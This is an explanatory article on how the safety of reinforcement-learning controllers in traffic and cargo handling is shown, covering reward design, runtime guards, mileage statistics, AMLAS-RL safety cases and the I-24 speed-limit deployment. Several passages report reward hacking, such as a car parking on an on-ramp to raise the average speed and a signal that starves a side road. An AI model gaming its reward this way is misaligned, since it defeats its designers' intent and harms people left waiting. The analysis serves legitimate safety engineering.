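# Reinforcement-learning controllers in transport and cargo handling: how their safety is shown

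## What a reinforcement-learning controller is and what must be shown before it is used

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to increase its total score over time. Engineers use RL to build controllers, which are programs that take in measurements and put out commands, such as a speed limit for a motorway sign, an acceleration for a car, or a route for a warehouse robot. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews over a hundred papers on such uses, from traffic control and taxi services to bus systems and electric vehicles.

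RL is one way to produce a learned controller, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training or optimisation instead of hand-written rules. Another is imitation learning, in which a program copies recorded human behaviour. The label "AI" covers both, but the difference matters for safety because an imitating program starts from things people have done, while an RL program is trained to maximise a score and may do so in ways nobody has tried.

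### A controller that picks a following gap

A car on a motorway might have a controller that decides, once a second, how much room to leave behind the vehicle ahead. The state is the situation at that moment, described by the car's speed, the present gap and the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The action is the gap the controller chooses, such as one, one and a half or two seconds of travel. A formula called the reward function then scores that second of driving. It might add a little for a short gap, which lets more cars fit on the road, subtract something for hard braking, and subtract a great deal for a crash.

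The policy is the trained function that maps states to actions. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, define it as the probability of taking each action in each state. The control problem is modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Real controllers usually observe only part of the state. For example, a car's radar may not detect a queue around a bend.

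Training does not aim at the highest reward in any one second. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present second, r₁ for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Traffic is partly random, so the same policy earns a different return on each trip, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return, called the expected discounted return. At γ = 0.99 and one decision a second, a reward 100 seconds ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one ten minutes ahead for about 0.25%. A crash in the next few seconds therefore has a large effect on the return, while a traffic jam that takes ten minutes to build up has almost none.

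One common family of training methods, Q-learning, estimates the return that follows from each action in each state. Suppose the estimate for "short gap at this speed" is 50. The car tries the short gap, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimate of 52. This gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.99 × 52, or about 52.5, so the program moves the old estimate a small step from 50 towards 52.5. After millions of such steps the estimates settle, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states to list, a neural network stores the estimates, and an engineer can no longer check the controller by reading it.

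### The simulator and the road

An untrained policy picks gaps more or less at random, and it has to crash many times before the reward deductions steer it away from crashing. This is the main reason training happens in simulation, though simulation is also faster. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) trained robot cars to decide whether to stop or go among human-driven cars at junctions without traffic lights, using a simulated copy of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. Each version took 30 to 40 hours to train on a single desktop computer.

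The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator in which a policy learned and the world in which it has to work. Li and colleagues note that simulation easily produces large amounts of varied data, but that designers find disruptions and accidents hard to simulate, which leaves a gap of unknown size. Islam and Li's work illustrates one source of the gap. Their simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance from the car ahead and how fast it is closing on that car. The formula doesn't account for distractions such as looking at a phone, so a policy trained only with these drivers may have learned to rely on other drivers paying attention.

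Engineers therefore test in steps. In an open-loop test, they run the policy on real measurements and record its commands without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, the commands take effect and change what happens next. Only a closed-loop test can reveal how drivers react to the controller, or whether small errors accumulate until the vehicle is in a situation it never encountered in training. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared RL with imitation on simulated race tracks and on a small physical car, and one lesson he drew is that low error does not necessarily indicate success.

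### Reward hacking, collisions and congestion

Even in a perfect simulator, a policy can score highly by doing something its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a traffic signal earns one point for every car that crosses a junction. A green light lets through one car a second from the main road, which has two lanes and a standing queue, but only one car every two seconds from the single-lane side road. Each second of green on the side road therefore loses half a point, and nobody crosses for several seconds each time the lights change. The highest-scoring policy keeps the main road green for as long as its queue lasts, however many drivers are waiting on the side road.

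Scoring by queue length is gentler but has a similar flaw. Raeis and Leon-Garcia point out that it ignores how long each driver has already waited, so ten drivers who wait 30 seconds each add the same penalty as one who waits five minutes. They propose a reward that gives a driver who waits w seconds a total penalty of w + kw², where k sets the weight on fairness. At k = 0.1, the ten short waits add a penalty of 1,200 and the single long one adds 9,300, so the reward strongly favors letting the lone driver through.

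Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is more drastic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway on-ramp where the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all cars. The RL-controlled car stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Traffic on the main carriageway no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose, while everyone behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

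Nothing crashed on that ramp, so a safety check that counted only crashes would have passed the policy. A collision failure is a crash or near miss that results from a controller's action or failure to act. A congestion failure occurs when machines stop, queue or block one another so that traffic or cargo no longer moves, even if nothing is hit. The blocked ramp and the starved side road are both congestion failures. Congestion can also cause harm, for instance when an ambulance is stuck in the queue.

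A policy can learn to stay stopped even when the reward function penalizes it. In the merging experiments of *Act to Reason* (2021), a car that had stopped to wait for a space sometimes stayed on the ramp after the traffic had moved on, despite the penalty. Further random exploration during training overcame this. But the researchers then kept whichever of the last five saved versions of each policy had the fewest accidents, and a car that never leaves the ramp would have few accidents.

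Islam and Li measured congestion directly, as the longest unbroken period in which some approach to a junction had average waits above 60 seconds. An earlier RL controller with no fairness term left an approach congested for 270 to 437 seconds of a 500-second window, depending on the share of robot cars. Their own version, which loses reward when queues are unequal, cut this to 139.5 seconds when 90% of cars were robots. I would put less weight on their comparison with ordinary traffic lights, which left at least one approach congested for the whole window, because that result suggests a badly timed signal plan or more traffic than any fixed plan could clear.

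### Three ways to restrain a policy

The simplest way to restrain a controller is to include a penalty in its reward. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of cars merging from a ramp, a car loses reward if it collides or if its time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. A separate deadlock penalty is larger the closer a stationary car is to the end of the merging lane.

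A policy will still accept a penalty when the gain is large enough. In the example of the car's following gap, suppose the short gap earns 0.1 more reward per second than the long one, and a crash subtracts 1,000. Ignoring the reward lost after a crash, the short gap scores higher as long as it adds less than one crash per 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours of driving. A penalty a hundred times larger changes that threshold to one crash in about 280 hours. No finite penalty rules out crashes entirely, and a very large one may teach the car to hardly move, because that is the safest way to protect its score.

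Constrained RL takes safety out of the price and states it as a limit. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E means the average over many trips and d is the limit. If c is 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 otherwise, then, discounting aside, the left side of the limit is the chance of a crash per trip. A designer can argue about "no more than one trip in a thousand" with a regulator, which is hard to do with a penalty of 1,000. In practice the training program often works with r − λc and raises the weight λ whenever crashes exceed the limit, so that it finds the right price by itself.

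The limit in constrained RL applies only to the average over trips in the simulator. A policy that crashes on one foggy trip in ten, and never in clear weather, satisfies a limit of one crash per thousand trips if one trip in a hundred is foggy. The limit therefore does not bound the risk on a particular trip, such as one on which a child runs into the road. Training may also stop before the policy fully meets the limit.

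A runtime guard is separate logic, usually hand-written, that runs alongside the policy and blocks or replaces any action that breaks a rule. Some guards switch to a simple backup controller that engineers have already verified, and others change the command only as much as the rule requires. A related method, action masking, removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Guards are common in the field because they enforce the rule whatever the neural network outputs, and because engineers can examine a short piece of hand-written code far more thoroughly than a network. The learned speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, for example, have guards. The guarantee depends on the guard's sensors and on its assumptions about things like braking distance, and it covers only what the rule covers, so a guard against hitting the car ahead does not protect against a car from the side.

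Guards also affect training. Hamilton trained policies for a pendulum and for simulated spacecraft docking with and without a guard, and with and without a punishment when the guard stepped in, partly to find out whether the policies come to depend on it. He found this dependency in his results. If the guard always catches a mistake, nothing in training discourages the policy from making it. Islam and Li therefore combine a guard with a penalty. Hard-coded logic overrides a robot car's unsafe "Go", and the policy loses a point each time.

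Guards most often stop the vehicle. This prevents most of the collisions that the policy would have caused, although a car behind may still hit the stopped vehicle. But every car in the lane behind has to stop too, and if four vehicles with the same guard reach a junction together, each may wait for the others. Testing a rule that only forbids movement cannot reveal this problem, because standing still never breaks the rule. Islam and Li's safety measure can mislead in the same way. It is the share of "Go" actions that the guard overrides, so a policy that never chooses "Go" has no overrides.

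Hard limits can also help prevent congestion. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the policy sets only the length of each green light, between 15 and 60 seconds, and the order of the phases is fixed. With four phases, a side road would wait a little over three minutes at worst for its green, whatever the reward function. Such a rule is harder to write for a car, because it is sometimes wrong for a car to keep moving.

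### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a developer has settled on a policy and a guard and wants to show by testing that failures are rare. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants that chance to be small, at most α, so that a clean record would be a surprise if the true failure rate were as high as p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and taking logarithms gives n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

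n = ln(1/α)/p

To support a claim of fewer than one blocked junction per 1,000 trips at 95% confidence, a fleet needs about 3,000 trips without a blocked junction. This figure is ln(1/α) divided by the claimed rate, where α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3.

Road deaths are far rarer than that. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

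The figure is now mainly of historical interest, and the argument behind it was not quite new at the time. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, complained that the published paper cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who made the argument in aerospace almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations.

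The benchmark has also changed slightly. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives the latest full-year rate as 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives 1.02 for the first six months of 2026, but the rate is usually higher in the second half of the year. The table applies the formula to each rate for the same fleet of a hundred cars.

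| Event and period | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Deaths, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million | 12.4 years |
| Deaths, January–June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million | 13.4 years |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

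A test fleet can drive enough miles to prove its safety on injuries and crashes, but not on deaths, and the proof takes longer as human drivers become safer. Kalra and Paddock stress that even these mileages are lower bounds. A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

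The formula also assumes that every mile is alike and that the controller doesn't change. If engineers retrain the policy after 200 million miles, that record strictly applies only to the old policy. Miles driven on dry motorways in Arizona are weak evidence of safety in snow, and simulated miles, however many, show how the controller performs in the simulator.

### The safety case

No single test can show that a system is safe, so developers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a vehicle, that environment is its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which it is meant to work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the case into claims, evidence, and the arguments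 that connect them. The claim might be that a delivery vehicle will not hit a pedestrian at a crossing, and the evidence might be brake tests, simulated crossings and a proof about the guard. The argument has to show why these together support the claim. Lee and colleagues hold that the classical form fits AI poorly because it assumes that engineers designed the system to a precise specification, whereas developers discover what a trained system does after training it. They are mostly concerned with generative AI, and a traffic policy with three possible actions and frozen weights is much closer to an ordinary component. But it still has no line-by-line specification to check against, and the argument must be re-examined after each retraining. This is one reason to build the case in stages, as one published method does for a learned delivery vehicle. The case also needs a claim about congestion,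 because a case that covers only collisions leaves out the stopped car on the ramp. Finally, it needs in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety events once the system is in use, to find out whether either claim was wrong.

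## A worked safety case for a learned delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Researchers at the University of York in England designed it for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a car's camera system that must recognise stop signs. The method has six stages, each with an argument pattern, which is a diagram of claims with blanks that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

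The stop-sign system learns from a fixed set of photographs, each with a right answer. An RL policy generates its own data as it drives, and nobody can tell whether a turn of the wheels was right until many steps later. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the six stages to RL under the name AMLAS-RL. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle, which fails verification.

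### The vehicle and its requirements

The vehicle steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It has to reach a goal in a space with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which stand for anything that could harm the goods, such as radiation. All positions are random. Sixteen range sensors detect the goal, sixteen detect the unsafe zones and sixteen detect the obstacle. The policy takes these 48 readings and outputs two wheel speeds. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

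Stage 1, scoping, produces the list of safety requirements that the learned component has to meet, and AMLAS-RL leaves it unchanged. The team begins with a HAZOP, a structured review of how an operation could deviate from its intended course and what harm would follow. In the example, about 20 time steps in unsafe zones over a mission put the goods at substantial risk, and a crashed vehicle puts the workers who retrieve it at risk. The team sets three requirements:

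- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60%.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

These are teaching numbers, since no depot would accept a crash on every tenth delivery.

In Stage 2 the engineers translate the requirements into terms that suit machine learning. This is hard for the stop-sign system, because they have to turn a distance on the road into an accuracy score for boxes drawn on an image. The delivery policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. Imrie and colleagues point out that this would change if the policy only steered. For RL, the engineers also use this stage to identify which requirements conflict with the reward. A shortcut through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle may bring the vehicle to the goal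 sooner, so the team marks the two requirements that forbid these routes for special treatment in training.

### Plans in place of datasets

Stage 3 changes most in AMLAS-RL. In AMLAS, it produces three datasets, one for training, one for the developers' tests and one for independent verification. AMLAS-RL replaces these with three plans. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to the simulator. The simulated sensors must match the real ones, the physics must be accurate, training must revisit awkward situations often enough, and the simulated world must cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.

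The training plan for the delivery vehicle calls for 500 practice missions with every object in a random place. Each mission ends at the goal, at a collision or after 500 time steps. That limit is twice as many steps as the vehicle's energy allows, so that the policy explores more. Under the internal test plan, the developers run 1,000 random missions with the real energy limit. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the policy to it. This plan has 500 random missions, 250 missions that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a mathematical check of a simplified model.

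The argument for the simulator's accuracy is weak. Imrie and colleagues state that Safety-Gymnasium, an existing simulation package, can capture the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is true by definition for a vehicle that exists only in the simulator. A team with a real vehicle would have to measure the sim-to-real gap, which would probably be the hardest part of the safety case.

Stage 4 produces the policy, a development log and the internal test results. The log records the reward function and the reasons for each design choice, which helps if the team later has to work out how the policy came to exploit its reward. Here the reward for each step is the vehicle's progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 if it is in an unsafe zone and minus 10 if it collides. This is the ordinary penalty method, with no hard limit in training. Stage 5, verification, works as in AMLAS except for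 the new plan.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 missions | Verification, 500 random missions | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

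The policy meets every requirement except when it starts near the obstacle. In those missions it misses the requirements on success and unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3 to revise all three plans. They do not discuss that once developers know about these starts, they can train on them, and the same 250 missions no longer give independent evidence. The verification team would need new hidden tests for every round.

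The vehicle therefore never reaches Stage 6, deployment, and Imrie and colleagues only outline what would happen there. The team would test the whole delivery, including what happens before and after the drive, and keep a log of failures. The log has to record sequences, rather than the single wrong outputs that are enough for an image classifier, because the mistake that causes an RL policy to crash may come many steps earlier. The team might add a runtime guard in response to the log, or find reward hacking in it. Their example is a policy that always drives in reverse, which could meet all three requirements and still endanger the vehicle's load.

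### Why the model check missed the failure

The check uses a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Because 48 continuous sensor readings allow too many states to list, the verification team reduces each moment of a mission to four quantities: the energy left, the distance to the obstacle, the distance to an unsafe zone, and a code for whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or at the goal. The team then runs 5,000 missions and counts how often each state leads to another. If the missions pass through a state 400 times and crash on the next step 8 times, the chain has a 2% chance of a crash from there. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, then calculates how likely the chain is to end at the goal or in a crash.

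PRISM's answer is exact for the chain, but the chain contains little more than the 5,000 missions. Energy falls by one each step, so it works as a clock. Suppose that N missions are run, that n(s) of them are in state s at some step, and that n(s→s′) of those move to state s′ next. If the chain keeps every energy level separate and begins with the same mix of starts, the share of the chain that is in s′ one step later is

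Σ [n(s)/N] × [n(s→s′)/n(s)] = Σ n(s→s′)/N

where the sum runs over all states s. The right-hand side is simply the share of the real missions that were in s′ at that step. The same holds at every later step, so the chain's success rate equals the plain success rate of the 5,000 missions, and so do its collision rate and its average time in unsafe zones. Grouping energy levels into bands would make the match approximate without adding any information.

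This explains why the model check agrees so well with the random tests. The 5,000 missions appear to have had ordinary random starts, and starts right beside the obstacle are too rare to move the average. The team could have started the chain 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, since that distance is one of the chain's four quantities, but few of the 5,000 missions would have started there. The four quantities also leave out heading, speed and distance to the goal, so a vehicle moving towards the obstacle can share a state with one moving away.

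The AMLAS verification pattern addresses this objection by requiring engineers to support with evidence the claim that a formal model sufficiently represents the learned one and its environment. Imrie and colleagues also write that a team should assess its simplified model, but they include no such assessment for the vehicle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018), an earlier York thesis, uses the verified simplified policy in the learning itself. A proof about the neural network would avoid the simplification. Researchers have produced such proofs for aircraft collision avoidance, but Paterson and colleagues note that the techniques do not scale to the networks in many industrial products.

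### What the test results support

The vehicle succeeded in 602 of 1,000 missions in the internal test, against a required minimum of 600. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would do at least that well in about 23% of such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 60% would have required about 626 successes. Adding the 500 random verification missions and the 5,000 used for the Markov chain gives about 3,926 successes in 6,500, or 60.4%, but the lower confidence limit is 59.4%. At a success rate of 60.4%, it would take roughly 40,000 missions to show that the rate is at least 60%. That many can be run in a simulator, but probably not on a physical robot.

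The failure near the obstacle is uncertain too. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 60% would succeed in 144 or fewer of 250 missions about a quarter of the time. The verification team was still right to count this as a failure, because in a safety case the developer must show that the requirement holds. The collision result there is also less certain than it looks, since a policy that crashes on exactly 10% of missions would have 19 or fewer crashes in 250 about one time in eight.

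It is also unclear whether a requirement for the average mission should apply to a particular kind of start. If a depot parked its vehicles beside a pillar, so that more than a quarter of its missions began close to the obstacle, the measured rates would put overall success below 60%, even though both sets of random tests passed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that a numerical argument overestimates safety when it ignores the quality of the test data or use outside the intended scope. The delivery vehicle's operating description should have stated how often each kind of start occurs.

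A more basic problem is that the requirement on unsafe zones limits each mission to 20 steps in them, while the tests report an average over missions. If four missions in five never entered a zone and the fifth spent 80 steps in one, the average would be 16, but a fifth of all loads would be at risk. With an average of 15.94, as many as three missions in four could exceed the limit. A mission that crashes early also adds few steps, so crashes can lower the average. The remedy is to count the missions that exceed 20 steps and to state how many are acceptable. By the formula for failure-free trials, a claim that fewer than one mission in 100 exceeds the limit would need about 300 missions in a row within it.

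No requirement deals directly with vehicles that stop partway. A test mission can end only at the goal, in a collision or with no energy left. In the internal test, 60.2% of missions reached the goal and 7.56% ended in a crash, so about 32% ran out of energy. Successful missions had on average 161 of their 250 units left, which suggests that many of the vehicles that ran out were stuck or wandering and would not have arrived with a little more time. With one vehicle in an empty space, the only loss is a delivery. In a busy aisle, stopped vehicles would cause congestion on nearly a third of missions, and a vehicle could still meet all three requirements.

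The paper also contains mistakes that matter in a safety case. Its Markov chain definition uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but in the PRISM properties the team requires code 2 with a probability of at least 60% and code 3 with at most 10%. A vehicle that crashed on most missions and rarely delivered anything would pass. The reward formula subtracts a cost that is already negative, so as printed the policy gains 10 points for a collision. Another figure, 7.56% of 1,000 missions, is not a whole number of missions. The low collision rates suggest that the mistakes are in the write-up and not in the software. But an outside assessor works from the written case. AMLAS requires a justification that the formal properties match the intent of the requirement, and an independent reader who checked this would have found the swapped codes.

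### Other safety arguments for RL, and real vehicles

Bragg and Habli (2018) took on a harder problem in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, that of a system that continues to learn after release. Habli later helped to develop AMLAS. They argue that such a system is acceptably safe if it is in a safe configuration and can change its behaviour safely as it learns, or can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state that is itself safe. They do not cover the evidence for these claims or apply the argument to an actual system. Their claim about the fail-safe state is still missing from the delivery vehicle's case, which needs it because a stopped vehicle is safe only if it has stopped in a safe place.

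*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a set of 17 questions that each call for evidence, developed with small drones in mind. It uses questions because a conventional safety case can reinforce its writers' bias by affirming claims. Three RL experts, two of them co-authors, tried the questions on their own projects, two involving drones and one involving small ground vehicles. Asked how the system would detect situations outside its training, one expert described a statistical distance between new sensor readings and the training data. Another admitted to having no complete answer and reasoned from an anomaly detector that the drone was assumed to carry. One planned display would warn the human overseer when a drone is stuck and needs a fail-safe. The delivery vehicle's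 requirements would not have prompted such a display. SAFE-RL sets no pass marks, so it is better at finding gaps than at showing that a system is safe enough.

The nearest thing to a physical vehicle is the QCar, a scale-model car made by Quanser. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), a thesis at York University in Toronto, presents a safety case for an RL policy that other researchers had already trained to cross an indoor four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to four cars use the junction, and the policy has no information about whether the others will drive cautiously or aggressively. Sivakumar applied only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS, so the case has no stage-by-stage argument about training data, learning or independent verification. The main performance target is to avoid collisions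 at least 96% of the time. The other specific requirements require the car to slow down or hold back, and a car that never entered the junction would meet them all.

No published work applies any of these four arguments to a vehicle in commercial service. AMLAS has been used more widely, including for an RL system that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, but that system advises doctors and does not control a machine. Companies may have better safety cases that they keep private. Sivakumar notes that developers seldom release them, partly because they reveal the system's design to competitors and attackers. Imrie and colleagues planned to repeat their delivery example on a physical robot, such as the wheeled Husky, after training in a different simulator, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

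## Speed limits set by learned agents on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

An RL policy has set legal speed limits since 8 March 2024 on 17 miles of Interstate 24, the motorway that joins Nashville and Murfreesboro in Tennessee. It controls 67 overhead signs, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Researchers also tested 100 cars with learned cruise control on the same road in November 2022.

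A variable speed limit changes with the traffic, and on I-24 it is mainly meant to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue, so they don't have to brake hard. Road authorities have used such limits since the 1960s, nearly always with hand-written rules, and I-24 began that way. From June 2023, each sign showed a limit close to the speed of the slowest traffic nearby, rounded to a multiple of 10 mph, and the signs leading up to it lowered the limit in steps of 10 mph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the learned system that replaced these rules in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. Vanderbilt University led its development, with the Southwest Research Institute, for the Tennessee Department of Transportation.

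### What the policy observes and what it earns

The system is a multi-agent one, which means that each sign counts as a separate agent with its own observations and its own reward. All the agents share one neural network. Every 30 seconds the software works through the signs in one direction, starting with the one furthest downstream, which is the last that a driver reaches. For each sign the network receives five numbers:

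- the traffic speed and the occupancy at the sign's own sensor, where occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor;
- the speed and occupancy at the sensor of the next sign upstream;
- the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream.

The network outputs a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The traffic speeds come from 60 roadside radar units and are averaged over all lanes and a 90-second window.

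Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward as a weighted sum of three terms, r = 0.2a + 0.3s + 0.5m. The adaptability term a is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign does not show 30, and otherwise 0. The safety term s compares the sign with the next one downstream. It is positive for an orderly step, such as 60 before 50, and negative if the limit is more than 10 mph above the downstream one. A sign showing 70 before a sign showing 50 scores −4. The mobility term m rises with the traffic speed v, capped at 70 mph:

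m = (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1)

This gives 0.38 at 35 mph and 1 at 70 mph. Mobility has the largest weight but the least influence. After weighting, failing to show 30 mph in a queue subtracts 2.0 points and a 20 mph step subtracts 1.2, while the mobility term never adds more than 0.5. The mobility term also depends on traffic speed, not the posted limit, so a sign can affect it only if drivers respond.

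The reward formula defines safety as an orderly sequence of speed limits and has no term for crashes. The claim that this reduces collisions assumes that drivers who slow down gradually crash less often, and evidence for that has to come from real traffic.

### Eight signs in training, 34 in testing

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator, on a seven-mile westbound stretch with eight signs before a busy on-ramp. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered and a queue formed. In the second hour, the flow halved and the queue cleared. The team had only 5% of the simulated drivers obey the signs, because it expected few drivers on I-24 to do so. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

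They then tested the policy in a simulation of the whole westbound corridor, with 34 signs. The policy needed no retraining because the signs share one network and use only local measurements. Each of three scenarios had ten random runs of three simulated hours. The table gives the results for the version with action masking, which is the version used on the road. Speed variation measures how much slower traffic is at one sensor than at the one before it.

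| Drivers who comply | Speed variation, no control | Speed variation, rules | Speed variation, learned | Longest queue, rules | Longest queue, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (two on-ramps) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.5 × no control | 1.3 × no control |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5.8 × no control | 2.4 × no control |
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 7.4 × no control | 4.1 × no control |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a 63.4% gain in safety and a 58.6% gain in mobility. Both figures match the 50% scenario, but the safety gain is measured against no control and the mobility gain against the rules. The policy was no better than the rules on speed variation, and it made queues longer than they were with no control. The team expected the longer queues because its simulation left out the capacity drop, the loss of flow that occurs on real roads once a queue forms at a bottleneck.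 Without that loss, slowing traffic early cannot save time. They add that fewer crashes might make up for the longer queues, but the simulation did not test this.

### Four rules and how the software enforces them

The federal manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that warn of slowing traffic. The safety term in the reward encourages this, but in simulation the policy without action masking still broke the rule up to twice in an average three-hour run. With a three-hour peak in each direction, that would be about four violations on a working day. Action masking prevents them by removing illegal speeds from the list before the policy chooses. If the next sign downstream shows 50, the software removes 70, and if it shows 30, only 30 and 40 remain. The mask is used only in testing and on the road, so the policy could not learn to depend on it during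 training, whereas some of Hamilton's policies came to depend on their guard.

Three guards change the limit after the policy has chosen it. The first, speed matching, exists because the traffic management centre wants limits that it can explain to motorists. If the policy picks 30, the guard posts

V = min(d + 10, f(v))

where d is the limit on the next sign downstream, v is the traffic speed and f rounds up to the next multiple of 10. The result must lie between 30 and 70. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded stretch of road, the guard posts f(v) within the same bounds.

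Suppose the next sign downstream shows 30 mph and traffic at the present sign is moving at 47 mph. The mask leaves 30 and 40, and the policy picks 30. The guard rounds 47 up to 50 but caps the limit at d + 10, so it posts 40. Without that cap, it would post 50 and break the step-down rule that the mask had just enforced.

The guard does not correct choices of 40, 50 or 60 mph, on the grounds that large mismatches are most likely at the lowest and highest limits. If a queue is moving at 20 mph and the policy picks 50, nothing corrects it as long as the next sign downstream shows 40 or more. The masked policy made such errors in simulated tests, failing to show 30 in slow traffic between 17 and 31 times per run.

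The next guard lowers any limit that exceeds the local maximum, which is 55 or 65 mph on some stretches. Operators can also set a temporary maximum, for example during roadworks. The last guard replaces any limit higher than both its neighbours with the higher of the two. If successive signs would show 30, 60 and 50 mph, it changes the 60 to 50, because the 60 would encourage drivers to speed up for only half a mile.

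### Whether a later guard can undo an earlier one

The guards run in a fixed order, and the software does not repeat earlier checks after later ones. In the example above, speed matching raised a limit from 30 to 40 because traffic was moving at 47 mph. Suppose traffic at the next sign upstream is moving at 27 mph, as happens between two stop-and-go waves, and that sign shows 30. A driver would then pass limits of 30, 40 and 30. The last guard treats the 40 as isolated and lowers it to 30, the limit that speed matching had rejected, which is 17 mph below the speed of traffic. The error is on the cautious side, since slow traffic lies just ahead, but it means the rule against isolated limits overrides the rule that limits should match the traffic.

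The guard for local maximums can cause a more serious conflict. If operators set a temporary maximum of 50 mph at one sign on an otherwise clear road, the policy still picks 70 there, and the next sign upstream, which takes that 70 as its input, also shows 70. The guard cuts the first sign to 50 only after the whole chain of signs has its limits. Drivers then meet a drop of 20 mph between neighbouring signs, which no later step in the published algorithm corrects. Operators could avoid this by manually entering maximums that step down towards the first sign. It is also debatable whether the federal rule, which concerns warnings of slowing traffic, applies to such a drop.

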